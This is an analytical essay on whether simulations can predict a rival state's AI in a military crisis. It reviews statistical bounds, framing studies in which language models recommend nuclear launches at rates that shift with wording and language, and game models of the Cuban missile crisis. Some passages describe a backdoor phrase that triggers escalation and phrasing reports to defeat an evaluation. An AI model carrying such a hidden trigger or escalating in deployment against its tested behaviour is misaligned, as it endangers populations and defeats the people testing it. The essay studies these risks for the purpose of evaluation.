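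Simulated contexts can be very similar to the real ones and still mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which the training examples and the real ones alternate along a line, as close together as one likes, but every training example has the answer 0 and every real one has the answer 1. The obvious rule learned from the training data is then wrong about the real examples almost every time. In the strait, the equivalent would be an AI that holds back when the deadline is an odd number of minutes and escalates when it is even, tested only on odd numbers. Nobody expects an AI to behave like this, but that expectation is an assumption about the AI, and we can't establish it from the runs alone.

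Adding detail to the scenarios makes the mismatch harder to avoid. Suppose a scenario consists of independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the simulations and in 60 per cent of real crises. The total variation distance is 0.10 with one feature, about 0.26 with ten and nearly 0.7 with a hundred, even though the mismatch in each feature stays the same. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar problem in studies that compare treated and untreated people. The more characteristics the researchers record, the harder it is to find comparable people in both groups. The effect is weaker when features are correlated, because each one adds less new information.

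D'Amour and colleagues also describe a way to avoid this problem. If some summary of a person's characteristics contains everything relevant to the outcome, the two groups need to overlap only in that summary. The same is true of A's problem. Suppose that B's AI responds only to whether it has less than an hour and whether it has a report of a missile launch. Contexts then fall into four classes, and the probability of defection is the same for every context within a class. A can apply the bound to the shares of those four classes and ignore the name of the strait and the wording of the cables.

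A can do better still by testing each class separately. With 1,000 clean runs in each of the four, Bishop and Povyakalo's method keeps the limit on the real rate at 0.3 per cent, whatever mix of classes the crisis brings. Lighter testing also helps. In the earlier table, if 100 of the 1,000 clean runs had used the ten-minute deadline, the limit when that class makes up 30 per cent of real cases would have been about 0.9 per cent instead of 30.3 per cent. Testers can also re-weight existing results by how common they expect each class to be, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. But if the classes leave out something that matters, re-weighting cannot correct for it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues find pairs of problems with identical training data where re-weighting greatly improves the predictions in one and ruins them in the other.

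In a program game, the rules determine the relevant features, but in a crisis A has to guess them. Changing one feature at a time would not be enough to check a guess, because some features may matter only in combination. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so simulating each combination 1,000 times would take about a billion runs.

Even a billion runs would not reveal the effect of a feature that A had not thought to include. B could train its AI to escalate whenever an order contains a certain phrase. If A never tried the phrase, it would see no escalation in any run, but the real rate would depend on how often B sent it.

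### Small errors in the payoffs

A may also misjudge the stakes. Suppose that B's AI chooses the action it expects to have the highest payoff, and that A's scenario gets those payoffs slightly wrong. A reassuring theorem about such errors comes from empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method in which researchers simulate a complex interaction many times and put the average results into a payoff table. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that if no payoff in the estimated table is off by more than ε, every Nash equilibrium of that table is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no player could gain more than 2ε by changing only its own strategy.

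The factor of 2 comes from the worst case, in which a player's equilibrium strategy is worth ε less than the table shows and the best alternative is worth ε more. The alternative is no better in the table, so its true advantage is at most 2ε.

However, a small gain is still enough to change the choice of an AI that always takes the highest payoff. Suppose that A's scenario gives the following payoffs, with A's first:

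| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.9 |
| **A escalates** | 2.9, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the simulation, if A holds back, B's AI gets 3 by holding back and 2.9 by escalating, so it holds back, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Suppose that mutual restraint is really worth 2.9 to each side, and that escalating against a side that holds back is worth 3. No payoff differs from the simulation by more than 0.1, and the theorem still holds, because a player who abandons mutual restraint gains only 0.1, which is less than 2ε. But the true game is a prisoner's dilemma, so B's AI escalates whatever A does. If A trusted the simulation and held back, it would get 0 instead of the 3 it expected.

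*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) shows that the approximate equilibria of an estimated game include all the exact equilibria of the true game. A could therefore list every outcome that is nearly stable in its table and know that the list includes the true equilibria. Here the list would contain both mutual restraint and mutual escalation, so A would learn that it could not rule out escalation.

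A can be confident of the AI's choice only if the margin is wide enough. If escalating against restraint had been worth 2.7 in the table, errors of 0.1 could have raised that payoff no higher than 2.8 and lowered the payoff for restraint no lower than 2.9, so the AI would still have held back. The choice can't flip if the estimated gap between the two actions is larger than 2ε. Tuyls and colleagues also work out how many samples a researcher needs to make ε small, but their samples come from the game they want to understand. If A's scenario misstates what the strait is worth to B, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong payoff.

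### Divergence over twenty turns

A simulation of a crisis can be nearly right at each turn and still end up far from the truth. Suppose the crisis lasts 20 turns and, at each turn, the simulator puts 2 per cent of the probability on the wrong responses. For example, the stand-in for A's government might send a stern reply 52 per cent of the time when the real government would do so 50 per cent of the time. After one turn, the simulated and real distributions of events overlap by 98 per cent. After 20 turns, they overlap by at least 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

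The 67 per cent figure depends on the error being no more than 2 per cent at every turn and in every state the crisis could reach, including states that the analysts considered unlikely. The AI must also follow the same rule in both settings, and the description of each state must cover everything that affects what happens next, including the AI's memory of earlier turns. The calculation treats any departure as permanent, but a real crisis might return to the simulated course, so the true overlap could be higher.

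Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive this result while improving a well-known theorem that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. The simulation lemma concerns a system that acts in an imperfect model of its environment. It limits how far the system's total reward in the model can differ from its total reward in reality. Later rewards count for less by a factor γ per turn, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the effective number of turns. If the model gets the rewards right and misplaces a share *m* of the probability at each turn, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the lemma limits the difference to

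γ*m* / (1 − γ)².

With γ at 0.95, which corresponds to about 20 turns, and *m* at 2 per cent, the limit is 7.6 out of a possible total of 20. The limit grows quickly with the length of the interaction because of the square in the formula. At γ = 0.99, or about 100 turns, it is 198, which is higher than the possible total of 100 and therefore rules nothing out.

Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which adds up the errors. After 60 turns at 2 per cent, addition gives a divergence of 120 per cent, which is impossible. Multiplying the overlaps instead gives 0.98⁶⁰, or a remaining overlap of about 30 per cent. Their version of the lemma reduces the limits to about 5.5 out of 20 and 66 out of 100, and they prove that no better general limit exists. The original lemma therefore exaggerates the problem, but long simulations still drift badly. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*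 (2022) gives compounding errors as the reason some researchers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

Sometimes a single step causes the error. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes models that learn from images and generate configurations the real system could never produce. In a simulated crisis, the equivalent would be a stand-in sending a message no real government would send. The AI would then spend the remaining turns responding to a situation that could not arise, and the 2 per cent assumption would already have failed.

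The overlap can also be used in the bound on defection. If the distributions of simulated and real 20-turn histories share at least 67 per cent of their probability, the total variation distance between them is at most 33 per cent. After 1,000 clean runs, the real chance that the AI defects at some point in the crisis could therefore be almost 34 per cent, which is too high even for Alice's stakes. At the same error per turn, she could rely on a simulation of at most ten turns.

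If the loss is a thousand times the gain, a 20-turn simulation would have to misplace no more than about 0.005 per cent of the probability per turn, even if the AI was certain not to defect in the simulated crisis. This limit assumes the worst case, in which every difference between the simulated and real crises leads to a defection. Most differences, such as a cable arriving an hour late, would probably be harmless, but A can disregard them only if it knows that the AI's choice doesn't depend on them.

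## How wording changes choices when the game stays the same

Game theory treats two descriptions with the same players, actions and payoffs as the same game, so differences in wording should not matter. If B's AI also treated them as the same, A's analysts would only have to get the payoffs right. They could write the scenario in their own words, even if B's officers might phrase the same facts differently in a real crisis.

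Let *G*(*c*) be the payoff table that a description *c* conveys. The table is enough to predict the AI only if π(*a* | *c*) is the same for every description that conveys the same table. A framing effect is a change in the AI's choice when the description changes but the options and payoffs stay the same.

People are prone to framing effects. In one experiment, they decided differently depending on whether the same game was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) cited this experiment and looked for similar effects in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They gave each model the payoffs of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and set each game in five social situations, such as a summit between heads of state or a chat between friends. They ran every combination 300 times.

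GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and its choices depended more on the situation than on the payoffs. LLaMa-2 responded to both. GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs, but it cooperated every time in games between friends, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who had tested it only on summits and business meetings would have had no reason to expect this.

### Stories, stories with numbers, and bare payoffs

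*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording on 15 newer models, the latest from the end of 2025. Its 1,535 scenarios cover risks from AI, such as military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario has a known payoff table, so the researchers could change how they presented the game without changing the payoffs.

The starting point was the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue with 1,612 usable entries. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, judged that 604 of these involved strategic interaction between several parties, then decided which of six standard games could describe each one. The six include the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. In Chicken, each side wants to stand firm while the other yields, but both do worst if neither yields. In the stag hunt, both sides do best if they cooperate, but a side that cooperates alone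 gets the worst result. Two other games reward the players for choosing the same option, and the last has no conflict and serves as a check.

A model matched the 604 risks to an average of 3.01 different games each. Because it was instructed to "be generous about game fit", this average doesn't measure how ambiguous real conflicts are. But it suggests that a short description of a conflict often fits more than one game, which would also be a problem for a government trying to choose one game for a real crisis.

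The matching produced 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game. For each pair, GPT-5.1 wrote a story to fit the game, told in the first person from each side, and recorded the payoffs separately as numbers from −10 to 10. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 then scored every scenario for realism and how well it matched its game, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

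Two further checks support the benchmark. A simple program confirmed that the payoffs had the right order in 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios. Two members of the research team sorted 30 stories into the six games without seeing any numbers and gave 26 the same label. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reader can usually identify the game from the words alone.

In the experiment, two separate runs of the same model each received one side's version of the story and recommended an action for that side. When the researchers presented the prisoner's dilemmas as stories, both copies cooperated in 47 per cent of cases. When they removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, with the options labelled "Action A" and "Action B", the models played the equilibrium of mutual defection at a mean rate of 91.2 per cent.

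The average conceals large differences between models in the story version, most of which disappear in the bare version:

| Model | Both cooperate: story | Both cooperate: bare payoffs | Both defect: story | Both defect: bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 5% | 30% |
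| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

A's analysts would have concluded that Claude 4.5 Opus always defects if they had tested it with the bare version, and that it almost always cooperates if they had used the stories.

Some of this may not be a framing effect. The stories mention wars, patients and lost jobs, which the bare tables leave out. An AI that cares about those people has a reason to cooperate that the two players' payoffs don't include. In that case, the table left out some of the stakes, and the AI may have responded sensibly to the information in each version. A's table of the strait could be incomplete in the same way, so A could still mispredict its rival.

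A cleaner comparison is between the story alone and the same story with the numbers added. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, adding the numbers lowered the rate of socially optimal choices by 10.6 percentage points on average and raised the rate of equilibrium play by 7.7 points. The GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B accounted for most of the change, as their rates of socially optimal choices fell by 15 to 30 points. The rate barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

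Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs lead models to reason more from self-interest. Some evidence comes from 12,255 written reasoning traces from four models. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points less common in traces that led to socially optimal outcomes, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common. However, this is only a correlation, and another language model assigned the labels.

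One robustness check isn't enough. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's choices barely changed when numbers were added beside the story, but its rate of mutual cooperation fell from 75 per cent to zero when the story was removed. The effect also depends on the game. In Chicken, switching from stories to bare payoffs changed the average rate of socially optimal choices by only 2 points, perhaps because the numbers make it clear that a collision is the worst outcome. But the rate fell by 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B and rose by 38 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

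Random variation explains little of this. The researchers ran 13 of the models five times on 278 of the stories, and on average 92 per cent of the runs matched the most common outcome for their scenario. So a model usually makes the same choice each time it sees the same wording, even when another wording would change that choice.

Adding one sentence can also change choices for reasons that game theory recognises. In a further experiment with six models, the researchers told each copy that the other side had committed to the cooperative action. In Chicken, the best response to a side that will yield is to stand firm. Both copies often did so, and collisions rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent when the commitment was a contract and to 26 per cent when it was only a message. The added sentence gives new information about the other side's conduct, so this isn't a framing effect. But A's analysts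 would have to decide whether to include such a sentence, and the result of their simulation could depend on that decision.

### Order, layout and units

Other changes give the AI no new information about the stakes. The simplest is reordering the options. In the benchmark's pure coordination games, both copies must choose the same option, and it doesn't matter which. They did so about 85 per cent of the time with explicit payoffs, but shuffling the options lowered that rate by 10.5 points on average. The drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but about 21 for Qwen3 30B.

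Choosing the first option is a reasonable way to coordinate if both players see the same list, so part of this loss may come from removing a useful cue. Option order has no such use in the prisoner's dilemma. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B stories based on a single prisoner's dilemma payoff table. It presented each story twice, swapping which action was option A and which was option B. The swap changed the decision in 15 per cent of cases for Claude and Llama and in 21 per cent for GPT-4o.

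Robinson and Burden also varied the story's topic, its setting (the real world or an imaginary one) and whether the other side was an ally, an enemy or neutral. They had a language model write 100 stories for each combination. GPT-4o cooperated 72 per cent of the time with allies and 44 per cent with enemies. A player who cares only about the payoffs should ignore whether the other side is an ally or an enemy, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does.

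GPT-4o cooperated 59 per cent of the time on average in both real and imaginary worlds, but in stories about allies in fifth-century global politics, moving from the real world to an imaginary one reduced its cooperation from 98 to 37 per cent. A's analysts might well use fictional countries to keep a simulation politically neutral, and they could not tell from an overall average whether doing so had changed the answer.

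A statistical model given only the topic, the relationship, the type of world and the order of the options correctly predicted 70 to 74 per cent of the decisions, so the variation was not random. A could therefore learn something about B's AI by systematically varying such features. A weakness of the experiment is that the stories convey the payoffs only in words, and some may have described a slightly different game.

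Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, avoid this problem by stating the payoffs. They had two copies of a model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In one comparison, they changed the framing of the game from a neutral version to one that stressed morality or risk. In another, they gave the model the same persona, an account of what kind of player it should be, in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. The largest differences in cooperation, in percentage points, were:

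| Model | Framing of the game | Format of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the plain persona and 23.0 per cent with the descriptive one. For three of the four models, a change that looks like formatting had a far larger effect than an openly moral framing, so analysts who concentrated on loaded words would have missed the larger effect.

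The effect of wording also depended on the opponent. Switching from a plain to a descriptive persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, such as tit for tat. Against another copy of itself, the change was 75 points, because each copy's choices affected what the other did next. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but it shrank for DeepSeek. So if A tests B's AI against a stand-in that follows a fixed script, it may underestimate how much wording would matter against an opponent that responds.

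Changing the scale of the payoffs can change a model's choices. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged, just as converting prices from pounds to pence leaves a purchase unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma about a criminal interrogation. They multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models.

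Changing the scale also changed how the models responded to instructions. With no penalty larger than 1, all five cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. Han and colleagues note that game theory predicts no change only for an agent whose utility consists entirely of the stated penalties, and the story and persona may add other considerations. Whatever the explanation, the difficulty for A is that its analysts might give expected losses in thousands of people while B's reports count individuals, and they would have no reason to think this affected the AI's choice.

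### The language of the prompt

A and B may also write in different languages. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, translated a nuclear scenario without changing anything else. Two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and each round they choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and Beta can't retaliate. The prompt describes the first nine rounds, by the end of which Alpha has armed its weapons, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last round.

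Launching guarantees victory in every version, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied how much Alpha needed to launch. Alpha controls 10 per cent of the resource and Beta 55 per cent in the first version, both control 30 per cent in the second, and Alpha leads by 55 to 10 in the third. Nine models received each version in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination. These are some of the launch rates, as percentages:

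| Model | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Level: English | Level: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

Suppose A had tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Japanese on the version in which Alpha is winning. After 30 runs without a launch, A could have used the formula from Carter and Woolson to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the launch rate was below about 10 per cent. That is under the 20 per cent threshold from Alice's savings example, so A would have trusted the model. But A should not have trusted it, because in English it launched 40 per cent of the time.

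The models sometimes launched more often in other languages than in English. In the winning version, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but did so in 30 per cent of Portuguese runs.

GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini Flash 3 showed no consistent effect of language. The first four launched in nearly every condition, which left little room for a difference. Gemini Flash 3 sometimes held back in English but was no more restrained in Japanese. Touchent infers that language shifts a decision only when the model already hesitates, and even then not always.

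A poor translation could have produced the differences, especially since Claude Opus 4.6 did the translating. A second experiment makes this less likely. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the winning version in English or Japanese, with an added instruction to write all its analysis in one of the two languages:

| | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | 93% | 37% |
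| **Prompt in Japanese** | 80% | 7% |

The launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent while the scenario stayed in English, so translating the scenario can't have caused the drop. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. The instruction itself also had a large effect, since asking for analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

Moral language in the model's written reasoning may explain the difference. In the winning version, Sonnet used moral terms in 80 per cent of its Japanese answers and 43 per cent of its English ones. It launched in 1 of the 13 English answers that contained such terms and 11 of the 17 that didn't. This doesn't establish the cause. Touchent chose the list of moral terms after looking at the answers, and the model may have used moral language because it was already going to hold back.

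The language of a prompt can also affect choices in games without weapons. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common fund, which grows and is then divided equally. The group does best if everyone pays, but each player can gain by paying nothing. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation among language models collapsed faster in this game with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. It is hard to tell whether such differences come from the language itself or from the translation. Han and colleagues, for example, found that their Arabic and Chinese templates described penalties but told the model to maximise a reward, so they treat each language version as a different stimulus.

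### When rewording changed little

Some models are much less sensitive to wording. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game in which they could join a group that rewarded and punished its members. The original prompt described the rules in technical terms. The researchers then rewrote it as a story about a community project, in which the players made "investments" and chose between an "Independent Group" and an "Accountable Group". The rules and numbers stayed the same.

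Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5 per cent of its tokens with the original prompt and 94.0 per cent with the story. The second model, o1-mini, remained much less cooperative than Llama. The researchers conclude that the wording did not significantly alter either model's core behaviour, and they got similar results when they changed the game's parameters, such as the cost of punishment.

This is good evidence that a strong tendency can persist when the wording changes, but it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The share of o1-mini's decisions that contributed a quarter of its tokens or less fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent. The model still counts as a frequent free-rider, but a 24-point difference would matter to anyone relying on it. The story version was also run only once for each model, so chance could account for some of the difference. Both prompts state the payoff rules in full, so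 the comparison is closer to a test of rewording a story that includes numbers than a test of replacing the numbers with a story.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B also limit how far A could generalise from stability under one kind of rewording in one game. The model's choices were steady in the public-goods game and barely changed when Cobben and colleagues added numbers to their stories. But its rate of mutual cooperation fell from 84 to 8 per cent when they removed the stories.

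### What A's analysts would have to copy

The description is part of what the AI responds to, even when everyone agrees on the payoffs. To predict what B's AI will do, A needs to know both the stakes and the text the AI would receive in a crisis, including the language of the cables, the order in which an officer lists the options, the units in the casualty estimates and the format in which the system stores its instructions. B's staff and software would produce most of this text, and the staff might not know in advance what it would look like.

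A can partly make up for the effect of wording by writing each scenario in many ways. Four languages, three presentations and two orders of the options make 24 versions. Running each one 3,000 times would take 72,000 runs, which is feasible for software. A should then look at the worst result instead of the average, because B's AI might receive only the version in which it escalates. Even if the AI held back in all 24, the test would not cover a persona in a new format or an added request to analyse the situation in a particular language.

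B could also get around the test through wording, without swapping or retraining its AI. In the crisis, B's officers would only have to phrase their reports in a way they knew made the AI more willing to escalate. A's inspectors could verify that the AI in B's command centre was identical to their copy and still fail to predict its choice.

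## Whether either side could specify a real interstate crisis

A's analysts can write 24 versions of the collision in the strait only because they have already decided who is involved, what each side wants and can do, and how much each side knows. Rêgo and Halpern (2007) observe in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* that most work in game theory assumes that the players have common knowledge of all significant aspects of the game. Before a real crisis, somebody would have to specify those aspects, and neither A nor B is well placed to do so.

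The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a good test case because records from both governments are now available and game theorists have modelled it many times. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) gives a detailed account. In mid-October an American spy plane photographed sites the Soviet Union was building in Cuba to launch missiles that could reach Washington. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October. In return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately offered to take its own missiles out of Turkey.

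### From a payoff table to a crisis

*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) lists four elements of a game: players, actions, payoffs and information. A model of a crisis also needs an order of moves.

Dixit and colleagues argue that the missile crisis involved more than the two players a table would normally show, the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side was a coalition whose members had different aims and information, and neither leader fully controlled his own side. General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force ordered nuclear bombers to fly past their usual turnaround points towards Soviet airspace without telling Kennedy. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba because a local commander had read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Fidel Castro, whose country isn't in the two-player table, told his anti-aircraft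 forces to fire on American planes and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to rescind the order. In the strait, B's AI might have to respond to something A's coastguard did without orders, so a stand-in for A's president alone would not be enough.

The list of actions is just as hard to write. For the first few days, Kennedy's advisers, known as ExComm, seriously discussed only three options, all attacks. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had mentioned a blockade on the first day, but it won majority support only later. An analyst who drew up a table on 17 October could easily have left out the blockade, which Kennedy announced five days later. The names of the actions were also misleading, since the civilians thought an "air strike" would hit only the missiles, while the Air Force intended a much broader attack. One Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans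 did not know about, so no American table could have included firing it.

In a matrix game both players know the payoff table, but in the Cuban missile crisis the Americans did not find out that the Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October 1962, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. When Khrushchev sent a conciliatory letter and then a tougher one, ExComm, Kennedy's advisory group, concluded that hard-liners had forced the second on him or that he had lost control. But the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, had discussed and approved both letters.

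Governments were badly informed about their own side too. Soviet personnel in Cuba saw American spy planes overhead but did not report them to Moscow. In Washington, Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Kennedy reportedly put it between one in three and even. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, because junior staff had not known how far the leaders were losing control. An AI briefed by the president's office would have received an estimate at least thirty times higher than one briefed by Ellsberg's, and A's analysts would not know which kind of office would brief B's AI.

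Players in a matrix game choose at once, whereas the sides in a crisis take turns in no fixed order, and their messages cross. Dixit and colleagues report that Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw before the private ultimatum Kennedy sent on 27 October reached him, although the withdrawal looks like a reply to it. A scenario that put the ultimatum first would have given the simulated decision-maker a reason to back down that Khrushchev seems not to have needed.

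The American payoffs are hard to specify. The American military chiefs thought the missiles in Cuba changed the balance of power substantially, while McNamara thought they did not change it at all but were still a political problem. By the end of the crisis, McNamara was urging an invasion. The published models differ on which of these judgements to use in the payoff table.

### Three models of the same crisis

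Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, sets out two payoff tables. The first is the game of Chicken, which many analysts have applied to the crisis. Brams calls the second one "Alternative". Both give the United States a choice between a blockade and an air strike, and give the Soviet Union a choice between withdrawing its missiles and keeping them. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first:

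| American and Soviet actions | Chicken | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade, missiles withdrawn | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Blockade, missiles kept | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Air strike, missiles withdrawn | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Air strike, missiles kept | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |

The bottom row shows the largest difference. In Chicken, an air strike on missiles that the Soviets are keeping means nuclear war, the worst outcome for both sides. In Alternative, it is the best outcome for the United States, an "honourable" action that destroys the missiles. The best American response to each Soviet choice also differs. If the Soviets keep the missiles, the United States should stay with the blockade in Chicken and attack in Alternative. If they withdraw the missiles, the reverse is true. An AI that always chose the highest-ranked outcome would therefore make opposite choices in the two tables, whatever the Soviets did.

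Brams thinks that Alternative fits the historical record better. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, said that an immediate attack would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse", which suggests that the Americans did not regard it as a victory. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from the crisis itself, so an analyst writing the table in September 1962 would not have had it.

Standard game theory does not predict the compromise in either table. Chicken has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each one side wins and the other gives way. Alternative has none, because in every cell one side would gain by switching. Brams explains the compromise with different rules, which he calls the theory of moves. Play begins from an existing state of affairs, the players take turns to switch, and each looks ahead to where the sequence will stop.

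Play in Alternative starts from the blockade with the missiles still in place. If the Americans move first, they attack, the Soviets then withdraw, and both sides end with their second-worst outcome. The Americans don't return to a blockade because the Soviets would respond by restoring the missiles. If the Soviets move first, they withdraw, the Americans have no reason to go further, and both sides get their second-best outcome. So the Soviets do better to withdraw at once, which matches what happened. But both sequences use the same payoff rankings and the outcome depends on who moves first, so an analyst who got all eight rankings right could still have predicted an air strike.

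Dixit and colleagues use a different model, a game of Chicken played over 13 days. Each day, each side either concedes or defies the other. If only one side concedes, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither does, the probability of disaster starts at 1 per cent and reaches 100 per cent on the last day, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect. Neither side knows how bad the other thinks a nuclear war would be, and the model treats this loss as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10.

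Suppose that on the last day a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival will concede. If it concedes, it expects to lose half a point, because it loses 1 point only when the rival stands firm. If it stands firm and would lose *C* points in a war, it expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × *C*. Standing firm is better when *C* is below 2. The calculation is longer for earlier days, but the governments that fear war most still concede first, so the ones standing firm near the end are the toughest. One in ten would never concede, because they consider war better than backing down.

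In this model, the cumulative probability of disaster over the crisis is near 60 per cent. Dixit and colleagues stress that their inputs are guesses, although the results changed little when they varied the maximum cost of war between 5 and 20. Brams's preferred model leads to compromise and contains no nuclear war. The crisis's peaceful ending doesn't show which model is right, because a 60 per cent chance of disaster still leaves a good chance of peace.

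Brams calls the tables a skeletal picture and notes that both sides considered other options, such as trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. Kennedy secretly offered to remove the missiles in Turkey, so part of the settlement lay outside both tables. Experts have had decades to study this one crisis, with documents from both capitals, and they still disagree about the payoffs, the order of moves and the danger. A's analysts would be choosing a model for a crisis that hasn't happened, and Cobben and colleagues' language model matched each short description of a conflict to three standard games on average.

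### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage explained in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) why any such model has to leave things out. Nobody can plan for every possible state of the world, so people reason about a "small world" that lumps many states together. In one of his examples, a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible may treat each car as a definite outcome, but owning the convertible is itself a gamble on things like whether he will get a long holiday somewhere warm. An outcome in the small world is therefore a set of uncertain prospects in the larger one.

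In the strait table, A gets 0 when it holds back and B escalates, but that 0 covers everything from a tense week at sea to a nuclear strike. It can be a fair average as long as the probabilities of those outcomes stay the same. If they shift, for instance because B has moved its missiles closer, the payoff changes even though the cell's label stays the same.

Savage could give no rule for choosing a good small world and thought it took judgement and experience. Those may be enough for someone buying a car, but A has to justify its small world to a cabinet that will risk the country on it, and guess which small world B's AI will use.

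### When each side plays the game it believes it is in

Peter Bennett, an operational researcher, developed the theory of hypergames in the 1970s to model conflicts that the sides see differently. Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, describe it as a generalisation of the ordinary game model and apply it to a case in the oil shipping business. A hypergame contains a separate game for each player, made up of what that player believes. Trencsenyi and colleagues explain that a player can be wrong about any part of the game, whether by leaving out something that exists, including something that doesn't, or making some other mistake.

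The German invasion of France in 1940 is the best-known example. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, reconstructs an analysis of it by Bennett and Malcolm Dando. Germany's payoff comes first:

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
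| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

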